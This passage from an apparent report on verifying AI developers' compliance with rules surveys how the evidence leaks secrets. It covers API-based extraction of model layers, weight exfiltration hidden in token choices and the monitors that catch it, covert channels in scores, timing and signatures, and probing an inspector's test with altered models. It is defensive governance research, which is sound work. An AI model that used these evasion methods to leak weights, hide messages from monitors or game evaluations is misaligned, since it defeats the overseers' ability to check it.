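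If an honest inspector used the same method to look for the banned virus protocols, the result could justify a closer look at the data but would be too weak for a verdict. The collection is large, at 100,000 protocols, but the inspector would also need similar protocols that the developer definitely hadn't used, and a close comparison model, which probably only the developer could supply. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the team had left out also became more likely because the model had trained on similar papers, and this effect was larger than that of training on a paper directly. A model that learned virology from permitted texts could therefore look as if it had read the banned ones. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that the boundary between training texts and other texts is itself blurred, since an outside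 text may largely repeat a training text and a paraphrase may preserve its sensitive content.

To protect its sources, the developer can refuse to release probabilities for individual texts and insist that the perplexity test use text written after training ended. The inspector then has to keep commissioning new text.

### Rebuilding part of a model from its answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that ordinary customers could extract exact information about commercial models. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of h numbers into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

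scores = W · g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is the internal list and W is the last layer, a table of weights. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. All the score lists are therefore mixtures of the same h basic lists. If h were 2, a third list would be a mixture of the first two. An outsider who collects enough lists can find h by counting how many are independent. They can also recover W from the lists, except for an unknown h × h table that mixes its columns.

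Companies didn't show customers every token's score, but some showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score, which was enough to work out the rest. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

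The last layer is a small part of a model. If the trillion-parameter model had a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000, its last layer would hold 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the token the model chose and no longer let customers adjust scores. Some customers had used these adjustments to control the form of an answer and lost that option. Adding noise to the scores would also have worked but could make the models less useful.

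The restrictions made the attack expensive but did not stop it. Ellis and colleagues estimated the width of 32 open models from the remaining probabilities, with an average error of 23%. By also measuring how long a model took to begin its answer, they estimated the number of layers and the parameter count to within about 53% on average for models above three billion parameters. The attack typically needed 4 × 10^11 tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. A test of 500 questions with 300-token answers produces only 150,000 tokens, so limiting the number of questions protects the developer well against this attack.

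An API that accepts score adjustments can also leak even if it shows only the chosen tokens. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding during the adjustment reveals information about the original scores. They recovered the last layer of a small model, up to the same kind of unknown mixing. They also proved that subtracting the highest score before the adjustment stops this leak under a certain condition.

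A hostile inspector may have an easier way to learn the model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe work by Li, who asks models about obscure facts that they can't work out by reasoning. Larger models can store more facts, so Li can estimate a model's parameter count by comparing its accuracy with that of open models of known size. An inspector could fill its secret test with these questions and estimate the model's size from the score it is permitted to see. The developer can't read the questions to check for this, but it can insist on a pass or fail result, or ask a neutral reviewer to confirm that the questions fit the subject of the rule.

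A rival that wants the model's abilities may not need its weights. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, tried to copy a mathematics model's ability by training another model on its outputs. Training on only the highest token scores transferred 12% of the ability that only the original had, training on complete scores transferred 56%, and training on the generated text transferred 96%. Hiding probabilities is therefore of limited use if the inspector takes away thousands of written answers. The developer is safer if the enclave grades the answers and deletes them, but then the inspector can't read the answers and notice odd ones.

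An inspector can also design questions whose replies are of little use for copying the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) does this for fairness audits. Under standard assumptions, rebuilding the model from the replies is computationally hard.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Written answers can also carry a hidden message. Tampered software running the model can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and a partner who receives the answers can decode them. That partner could be an inspector who is allowed to take full answers away. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to limit how fast information can leak this way.

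Their defence relies on the fact that a model's random choices come from a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second machine should choose almost the same tokens. A trusted machine therefore reruns a random sample of the logged answers and looks for tokens that don't fit. Small rounding differences leave about 2% of tokens open. If the check accepts |A_t| different tokens at position t, the whole answer can carry at most

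Σ log2 |A_t| bits

With a vocabulary of 100,000 and no check, 100 tokens could carry 1,660 bits. If the check accepts only one token at 98 of the positions and two tokens at each of the other two, the 100 tokens can carry 2 bits.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of its original size, with a false alarm rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. At the same rate, stealing the two terabytes in the running example would take more than 400 days, and the developer would probably have a newer model by then. These estimates assume that nobody has falsified the logs, that the attacker can't predict which answers the machine will rerun, and that there are no side channels.

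The team left open how to combine many slightly suspicious tokens into one alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) first tests an alarm that goes off at the first token the earlier method rates dangerous. This alarm went off in nearly every series of honest answers and missed an attacker who didn't know the seed. The paper's own method evaluates whole answers and adds up the evidence over time. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the traffic resembles the honest answers used to set it up. It caught that attacker every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

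An attacker who knows the seed can stay hidden by changing a token only where two choices are almost tied. On one model, an attacker who leaked 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 answers in the test. If each answer had 300 tokens, the attacker would have leaked about 2,280 bits. This is negligible compared with two terabytes of weights, but enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Rerunning answers can therefore protect the weights but not small secrets, which are safe only if the answers stay in the enclave.

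### Signals from the inspector's own program

The inspector's program can read the private assets, so it could leak what it reads through results that the plan permits. A whole-number score has no spare digits to hide a message in, but the program can still mark up to seven correct answers wrong and use how many it changes to encode part of a secret. This gives eight possible signals, or three bits, and changes the score on 500 questions by at most 1.4 percentage points. To prevent this, the developer has to be able to read the scoring code, or a second program has to grade the same answers inside the enclave.

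A program's running time can reveal more than its verdict. If the program may finish at any second within an hour, its finishing time has 3,600 possible values and can carry almost 12 bits of information. Crashes and error messages can also leak information. The fixed message length and sending time that hide the verdict from the developer also prevent these leaks, provided the enclave replaces all errors with one standard code. The inspector then has to wait as long for an easy check as for the slowest one, and can't tell why a run failed.

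Even if an auditor can send only fixed messages, it can leak a secret through the timing of a false alarm. Suppose a rigged auditor checks the training code every week and raises one false alarm a year. The developer appeals and wins, and one mistake a year looks innocent. But the choice of week can carry 5.7 bits, enough to indicate which of 52 known training methods the developer uses. The auditor can't do this if it has no clock, no memory of earlier runs and the same instructions every week. If the inspector may send new questions each week, though, the inspector can hide the date in them.

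The developer can also test for this kind of leak. It prepares two copies of its files that differ only in a secret unrelated to the rule, such as the training method, and runs the check on both. The verdict should be the same, and any difference needs an explanation. A program that reacts only to a rare trigger will probably still pass this test. Reading the code is more reliable if the program is short, but if the program is a language model, nobody can rule out a hidden trigger by reading its weights.

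Taking a majority vote among five models, as with auditors whose weights are secret, makes such a trigger less useful. But one rigged auditor can still decide the verdict when the other four split evenly, so borderline cases can still leak information. The enclave must also keep the individual votes secret, because publishing all five could leak one bit through each auditor.

Voting can also improve accuracy. If each of five auditors is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because language models learn from similar texts and tend to make similar mistakes. The inspector also has to run five audits instead of one, and it loses the dissenting opinions, which could have shown it where to look more closely.

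### What the evidence gives away

The hashes, signatures and logs used to convince the inspector can also leak information. If the developer publishes the same salted hash every day until it updates the model, competitors can see when the model changes. They can also see whether two products use the same model. Using a fresh salt for each publication hides both, but the enclave then has to confirm privately that two different hashes belong to the same file.

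Encryption hides a file's contents but not its length. An encrypted file of two terabytes suggests a trillion parameters at two bytes each. The developer can add meaningless data until the file reaches an agreed size, such as four terabytes. The length of a Merkle proof also reveals roughly how many documents a dataset has, since a proof with 34 hashes means there are between about 8.6 and 17.2 billion. Dummy documents can hide the real number, but if half the entries are dummies, opening 300 entries gives the inspector only about 150 real documents to examine.

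The random values in digital signatures are a less obvious channel. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so one message can have a vast number of valid signatures. Signing software can leak data by generating signatures until one ends in the bits to be sent. Hiding eight bits takes about 256 attempts, and the signature is still valid. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this kind of channel while studying a scheme for verifying a US-Soviet arms treaty, and described it in 1983.

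The remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so that both sides can confirm that nothing is hidden in the signature. Encryption keys and nonces need similar care. Each side can commit to a random number before the two numbers are revealed and combined, so that neither side controls the result. But the chip's attestation signature uses the manufacturer's scheme, which the two sides can't replace.

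The machine can also leak information while it runs. Gloria Z points out that memory encryption leaves the pattern of memory accesses visible, and that a processor's performance counters, which count certain operations, can reveal secrets from inside an enclave. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker sharing a server with a model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

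A regulator who controls the machine could use these signals to infer the developer's architecture, while a developer who controls it could infer the inspector's questions. Programs that use memory in the same pattern for every input leak less but run more slowly. Shielding a whole site can keep the signals from reaching outsiders. However, an inspector may want to keep some of these measurements, because performance counters and power readings can also help it detect undeclared work.

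### How the developer could learn the questions

Test questions sent through an API can end up in the training data. Trask and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that this raises a model's score, and raises it more when the leak or the model is larger.

An enclave hides the text of the questions but may still reveal a lot about them. The size of the encrypted test file suggests how many questions there are, and the time between two steps can suggest how long a question or its answer is. The invented questions in a mock test show the format of the real ones and perhaps their topics. To limit these clues, the inspector can pad its files, process the questions in batches of fixed size, and write a mock test about an unrelated subject.

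A dishonest developer can also use differencing against the inspector. Suppose it submits two identical models, except that the second answers every question about anthrax wrongly. If the first scores 225 out of 500 and the second scores 213, the test contains at least 12 questions about anthrax. By repeating this with other topics, the developer can learn which subjects the test covers and train on them. The inspector can make this very slow by limiting the number of runs and giving only a single verdict for each. It should also require a hash of the deployed model before each test, so that the developer can't submit versions built only for probing.

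The inspector's own problems can also leak when inspectors give a model extra training to uncover hidden abilities, because the model may memorise some of the solved problems it trains on. If the developer gets this version back, or finds a saved copy on disk, it can try to extract them. To prevent this, the enclave has to destroy the altered weights after the test, so nobody can examine them later if the result is disputed.

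The inspector can also check for leaks afterwards with the coin-toss design that Banaei and colleagues used. It writes 200 pairs of similar questions and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which question to use and which to keep secret. When the developer submits its next model, the enclave measures how much more probable each question is under the new model than under the previous one. If the increase is noticeably larger for the used questions than for the secret ones, the used questions have probably leaked into the training data.

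This would take more pairs than the 13 in the OLMo experiment, because the inserted documents there averaged about 5,400 tokens and a test question may have only 100. A developer could weaken the signal further by paraphrasing the questions before training on them. The inspector has to write twice as many questions as it uses, but it gets some evidence about a breach it would otherwise see no sign of.

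The table lists the main routes. The last column shows what the inspector gives up when the two sides adopt the defence.

| Route | What it can reveal | Defence | Cost to the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining many counts | Single records, or almost the whole dataset | Fixed list of questions; noise with a limit on the total ε | No follow-up questions; small counts become unreliable |
| Membership inference | Whether the developer used a collection of texts; rarely a single text | No probabilities for individual texts; newly written test text | Can't test suspicious texts directly; has to keep renewing the test |
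| Token probabilities and response times | The model's width, depth and size; sometimes its last layer | Limited number of questions; no probabilities or exact times | Can't study how confident the model is in each answer |
| Questions about obscure facts | The model's approximate size | Pass or fail only; a neutral reviewer reads the questions | Loses the exact score, or has to show its test to a third party |
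| Written answers | Text for training a copy; hidden keys or, very slowly, weights | The enclave grades and deletes the answers; a trusted machine reruns a sample of any that leave | Can't read unusual answers or notice unexpected problems |
| Scores, running time and errors | A few bits per run about anything the program can read | Whole-number scores, open scoring code, fixed message length and time | Slower results; no explanation for a failed run |
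| False alarms from a rigged auditor | One chosen fact, or several over a year | No clock or memory; majority vote with secret votes | Pays for several audits; never sees the dissenting opinions |
| Hashes, file sizes and Merkle proofs | Dates of updates, number of parameters, number of documents | Fresh salts, padding and dummy documents | Has to open more entries; can't use size as a rough check |
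| Random values in signatures | Several bits per signature | Only one valid signature per message; jointly chosen random numbers | No loss of detail, but fewer signature schemes to choose from |
| Memory patterns and performance counters | The model's architecture, or the inspector's questions | Fixed memory patterns; restricted counters; shielding | Slower checks; fewer measurements for detecting undeclared work |
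| Probing the test with altered models | The topics of the inspector's questions | Few runs, one verdict each, on a model fixed by its hash | Fewer chances to repeat a doubtful test |

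## Checking when the inspector does not trust the developer's hardware

Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secret keys from commercial enclaves. A developer that extracts the keys from its own machine can put a genuine signature on a false report, and the inspector can't distinguish that report from a true one.

Trask and colleagues assumed that the machine's owner would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat, but an owner who can extract the key can cheat alone. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that Nvidia didn't intend the protection on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. If the inspector in the running example works for a rival state, it needs evidence that doesn't depend on a key inside the developer's chip. Arms controllers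 have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s.

### Red and green lights

If a nuclear state agrees to dismantle some of its warheads, foreign inspectors will want proof that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, but the host can't show them the design. One answer is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation, analyses the data internally, and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

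*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains what each side needs from such a device. Before agreeing to use it, the host must make sure it reveals no secrets (certification). Before every inspection, the inspector must make sure it works as designed and shows genuine measurements (authentication). In an AI inspection, certification corresponds to secrecy and authentication to soundness. The two conflict because somebody has to store the device. It will probably stay with the host, who could then tamper with it, but if the inspector took it home, the host would worry about what was still in its memory.

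The two sides also have to choose what to measure. They can check for an agreed attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, as Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency did in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. But then the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. Or they can compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. This catches more fakes, but the measurement contains much more secret information.

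The United Kingdom and Norway have been building an information barrier since 2007, in the first attempt at such research by a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a battery-powered device made from standard commercial electronics. It measures gamma rays from a piece of plutonium and shows whether the ratio of the isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the exact ratio. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but the team was still studying how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

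An exercise in December 2010 showed how hard authentication is outside a laboratory. British staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment played the host, and Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, the host withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on the container, or whether the host could fake the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. A developer that lets an inspector examine a computer but hides the cabling and the room around it would create the same difficulty.

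### Comparing two warheads without recording either

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so the host has to trust complicated electronics. A UK government description of its verification research sets a stricter standard, under which equipment must be unable to acquire sensitive information at all. Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to meet this standard using the idea of a zero-knowledge proof.

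They explain it with marbles. The host has two bags and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. It prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. The host then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and the inspector counts those. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. The totals don't reveal that number, because the inspector doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. A host could try to hide a difference by filling one pair unequally, but there is only a one in ten chance that the inspector doesn't pick that pair.

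In the real device, neutrons would take the place of the marbles. They pass through the warhead and hit a wall of detectors. In the 2012 design, each detector keeps only three bits of its count, which is a number from 0 to 7 that starts again at 0 after 7. The host preloads two walls with identical random numbers, then exposes one to the reference warhead and the other to the object under test. If a detector starts at 5 and the reference warhead adds 4, it ends at

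(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

If the object under test is the same, the matching detector on the other wall also ends at 1. If somebody has removed plutonium and the object adds 6 instead, that detector ends at 3. The inspector learns nothing from the 1 alone, because the starting number could have been anything. In simulations, the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead.

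The journal version by the same three researchers, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also reports that simulated diversions stood out clearly while the inspector learned nothing else. In slides from a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) describes preloading the detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead. A real warhead then fills in the negative, leaving every detector at about the same count. A cheating host could prepare one wall of detectors to match a fake, but the inspector chooses at random which wall goes with which object. Glaser puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

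*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a system that could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Its detectors are droplets suspended in a gel-like material and contain no electronics, so neither side could hide a back door in a chip. A later experiment, reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, hid the object's properties by placing a secret filter in the neutron beam. The inspector could learn at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter.

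### How weights differ from warheads

Confirming that two items are identical is the hardest part of this work, but it is easy for computer files. Two parties can compare hashes of the model weights, without a neutron beam. Checking a capability limit, however, requires running the model. Asking the trillion-parameter model 500 questions and generating 300-token answers takes about 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which no gel or simple battery-powered device can perform. The check therefore needs an advanced chip, which is the kind of hardware that is hardest to inspect.

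Weights are also easy to copy, so a developer that deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy, whereas a warhead that a host takes apart in front of inspectors is gone. Warhead designs change slowly, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, so a template soon goes out of date.

Limiting the size of the output protects weights much better than it would protect a warhead design, because a few numbers about a warhead's mass and shape can be highly sensitive. A small output could also reveal sensitive details of the developer's methods, so the limit protects those less well than it protects the weights.

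### Several enclaves from different makers

The cheapest response to a possibly broken enclave is to use more than one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats authentic results as the primary requirement and confidentiality as a further concern. Extra enclaves improve the first at the expense of the second. Suppose the inspector runs the same check on n enclaves from different makers and accepts a result only if all of them agree. If the developer can break each one with probability p, then

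P(forged result) = p^n

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The developer has to break every enclave to forge the result, but only one to read the inspector's questions. With p = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Number of enclaves | Developer can forge the result | Secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If the inspector's side hosts the machines instead, the weights are at risk. A developer might accept a 27% risk for a small old model, but probably not for its best one. The inspector could limit the damage from a broken enclave by giving each of three enclaves a different third of the questions. Breaking one would then expose only a third of the test, but it would also let the developer falsify a third of the score.

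These figures hold only if the enclaves fail independently, which is doubtful. Enclaves from different makers may use the same type of memory, so one trick for reading memory traffic could work on all of them. They may also share software libraries or a chip factory. If there is a 5% chance that a single technique breaks all three, the chance of a forged result rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and adding a fourth or fifth enclave would hardly reduce it.

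Requiring all three enclaves to agree also lets one faulty or sabotaged enclave block the result. Accepting two out of three avoids this but raises the chance of forgery to 2.8%, even if the failures are independent. Few companies make enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's version the most relevant to AI because the protected zone is on the AI chip itself, whereas AMD's is mostly on the main processor. The paper concludes that using enclaves to attest AI work for governance still requires research and development.

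### A small data centre that both sides have inspected

Extracting a key takes physical access, so another option is to keep the machine where neither side can be alone with it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that rival states could come to trust existing chips. The shared data centre they want for reruns would therefore rely partly on cruder measures, such as limiting how much information can leave the building and employing on-site staff who have little outside contact. They rate the feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to six years.

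Harack and colleagues would prefer to build the centre in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the hardware, guard the building and monitor it continuously, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each may also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory in an emergency, such as the host country or the other side seizing the building.

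The centre can be small if it only runs tests. Sixteen of Nvidia's B200 chips have enough memory to hold the trillion-parameter model, so a few racks could be enough for the 500 questions. Replaying even 1% of the training would need about 1,000 chips, as calculated earlier, and a much larger building to hold them.

People could also work there, to judge questions that no program can settle. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code at tightly controlled sites. In the Oxford proposal, human assessors would see only material that the developer had agreed to show, and would send out one bit per judgement. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies or, in extreme cases, live at an isolated site for years. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most situations, but possibly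 acceptable if the agreement would otherwise collapse.

Isolation also makes it harder to watch the building, because cameras and sensors that report to the outside need a connection that could leak secrets. One low-tech suggestion is to signal each verdict with a flag that observers can see from far away. Harack and colleagues say that construction could start at once, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They add that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

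### Recording the work and rerunning a sample

The small data centre still has to receive the right files. The most detailed proposal for connecting it to the developer's actual work is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft assumes that each side is a government working with all of its companies, and that each wants to avoid being caught. A side that cheats then has to escape every detection method every time. If cheating has a one in ten chance of being discovered, it isn't worthwhile when the penalty is more than ten times the gain.

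The system works as follows:

1. The developer's AI chips sit in closed groups, for example of a few hundred each. All traffic between a group and the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies data from a cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without interpreting it, and sends the signed hashes to the inspector. These serve as commitments. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
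3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer takes the data behind them, along with the model and settings, to an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers in the room receive the same data. The developer trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last, and each comes from a different supply chain. They check the data against the hashes, rerun the work, and test whether it complied with the rules.
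5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If there is no problem, the result may consist of nothing more than the hashes the inspector asked about.

If the developer can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output or the computers' results don't match, the two sides have to investigate.

Each set of computers also needs protection against its own fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. The draft therefore pairs them with a small, simple device that gives the fast chip the inputs and compares the chip's output with the one the developer claims to have obtained. The device withholds the claimed output from the chip so that a rigged chip can't copy it.

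Reruns are most useful if they match exactly, because a developer then cannot hide cheating within rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that two common programs for running language models can give exactly reproducible outputs at full speed, if the auditor has the right information and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya's draft lists the information: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it can be logged as a single number.

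Taps could also make it harder to omit the virus protocols from the declared training data. If the protocols reach the chips through the cable, they leave hashes that the developer must later explain. But they are such a small part of the training text that the inspector would need about 90,000 random samples for a 95% chance of sampling any of them. Training is also harder to monitor than answering requests, because many more chips exchange data. The closed group might have to include the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to handle the very fast links inside it.

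*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design in which the inspector's device sees only encrypted traffic. The inspector later picks an output at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less information the output can carry from undeclared work.

### How the developer checks every outgoing message

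In Cankaya's main design, the inspector's tap handles readable customer data and perhaps weights. The developer would not allow this unless it could confirm that only hashes leave the tap. The design relies on glass for that assurance rather than encryption, because the developer doesn't trust the device that would do the encrypting.

An optical splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one fibre comes out of two. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. With a splitter on the tap's outgoing cable, the developer receives the same signal as the inspector. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the developer can then compute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compare them with what the tap sent. If the tap has replaced a hash with part of a secret, the developer's hash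 won't match it. The tap's signatures must also come from a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

A tap that sends correct hashes can still send a covert signal by varying the timing or colour of the light. The developer's own equipment removes this signal by converting the light into electrical bits and resending them with a new laser, in batches or at random times. The tap doesn't attach timestamps, because their last digits could also hide information, so each side records when the hashes arrive.

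The developer's equipment could change or drop a message on the way, so a second splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the inspector's tap, which compares it with the original. The inspector's requests travel in the other direction over a one-way link with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other.

The auditing room uses the same method. The developer sees every message that leaves, and a message can leave only after the developer's own computer reaches the same result. The inspector can still get one bit of information out by making its computer give a wrong answer, which stops the message, so the two sides have to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate.

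The developer could also bypass the taps by sending data over radio, sound or power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that enclosures, sensors and jamming could limit such channels to a few kilobits per second, with parts costing less than 1% of the monitored cluster. The estimate is based on three weeks of research, not on a built system. At five kilobits per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about a century. But the same channel could carry about 300 tokens of text per second, or 26 million a day, enough for a secret model to answer a fair number of questions. The limit is therefore much better at preventing the developer from removing a secretly trained model than from secretly using it. The auditing room needs far stricter protection, because even a few bits leaked to the inspector may matter.

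### The two approaches in the Oxford report

Harack and colleagues aim for what they call verifiable confidential computing, where nobody else can see what the developer computes, but the developer can later prove exactly what it did. They describe two ways to come close to this, which differ mainly in where the commitments come from.

In the first approach, the developer's AI chips use their enclave features to produce the commitments, by signing hashes of the code, inputs and outputs. Both sides inspect the data centre and then monitor it with cameras and other sensors, so that nobody can attack the chips unnoticed. Some leading AI chips already have these features, so this approach could spread quickly. But it is uncertain whether the features can withstand attacks by a capable state, even with monitoring.

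The second approach puts the hashing in network equipment and sealed enclosures around the chips, much like MIRI's taps. It also works with older AI chips that have no enclave. The devices can be simple enough to make with older manufacturing methods, and the two sides could produce them together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown.

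In both approaches, the developer later sends the data behind the commitments to the neutral data centre, where enclaves run the inspector's secret tests on it, release the result and delete the data. The second approach therefore still relies on enclaves, but the decisive one is in a building that both sides guard. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, the sensitive data never leaves the developer's site, even in encrypted form, and no chip has to be trusted by both sides. Auditing on site means the developer doesn't have to send its weights abroad, but both sides have to secure an auditing room at every site.

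The Oxford report also describes a way to make a developer cooperate. The data centre can encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one from the developer and one from the inspector, so that the developer can't use the model until the inspector releases its key. A developer that has spent a fortune on training has a strong reason to resolve the inspector's doubts quickly. However, a rival state could abuse the inspector's power by inventing doubts to delay a competitor's model.

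An inspector can use both approaches at once, so that a developer who cheated would have to defeat both the chips' keys and the network devices. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make verification possible.

| Design | Main costs | Readiness | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several makers' enclaves | One run per enclave | Works today for small checks; not proven against states | That one attack won't break them all |
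| Small data centre inspected by both sides | Building, guards and isolated staff | One to six years, according to Scher and Thiergart | The guards, the inspections and the host country |
| Taps and reruns (MIRI) | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | Working draft; many parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole | Splitters, walls and guards; for each side, its own computers |
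| Enclaves on the developer's chips (Oxford, first approach) | Monitoring, plus a neutral data centre | Chips on sale; resistance to states unknown | The chip makers and the monitoring |
| Network devices (Oxford, second approach) | New equipment and enclosures, plus a neutral data centre | Needs research; perhaps months for the first devices | The devices, the enclosures and the enclaves in the neutral centre |

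### Is a mutually trusted chip necessary?

Cankaya urges researchers to stop trying to develop general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. He argues mainly that nobody can prove a chip has no back door. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections, the only chips that both sides could trust were extremely simple ones. Harack and colleagues add that checking the full structure of an advanced chip would destroy it. Using two computers, one trusted by each side, avoids the problem because neither side has to trust the other's computer.

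*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) takes the opposite view and proposes adding a trusted third party to AI chips, in the form of a device whose enclosure could resist even a determined state. The device could enforce a rule as well as check it, and it might need fewer guards. But both states would have to accept how it was designed and manufactured, and the nuclear researchers failed to achieve that for complex electronics. Harack and colleagues expect new features on AI chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Taps look more promising for an agreement in the next few years.

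Even without a shared chip, the two sides still have to trust the guards, the walls and cables, and the people who installed them. Cankaya's draft requires physical monitoring for the foreseeable future but doesn't yet explain how to install the equipment securely or supply it with power. An attacker can also build a replica of the system and practise attacking it in secret, although a real attack would have to defeat several layers of protection at once. Like every check on declared work, the system can't reveal a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about.

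The design also seems to protect the developer's secrets better than the inspector's. Every computer in the auditing room, including the developer's own, receives the same inputs. If the inspector sends its 500 secret questions there, they will be in readable form on a machine the developer built, inside the developer's building. Only the room's isolation keeps them secret. An inspector with valuable questions may prefer the neutral data centre.

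Requiring the computers to agree works well for exact calculations, but language models from different countries may reach different verdicts on whether a document contains dangerous biology, even when nobody is cheating. The developer's computer could also block every unfavourable verdict by rejecting it, though repeated disagreement would look suspicious. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch may come from cheating, faulty software or a random hardware error, but leaves the procedure for telling these apart to future work. If the inspector treats every fault as a violation, the inspection agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses too many, a cheat can pass off its failures as accidents.

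Much of the engineering has yet to begin. The hardware company Amodo Design, which is building prototypes, reported that of the 17 lines of work that taps and reruns require, four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates parts of such a system, cites the company's progress report.

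## Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware

With a cryptographic proof, the inspector doesn't have to trust any machine, guard or cable at the developer's site. The developer runs the check on its own computers and produces a file of numbers, which the inspector verifies on its own ordinary computer. If the result is false, the developer has practically no chance of finding numbers that pass.

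In the running example, the developer might want to prove that the weights behind a published commitment answer fewer than 60% of 500 questions correctly. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties such a proof needs. In plain terms, they are:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest developer can produce a proof that the inspector accepts.
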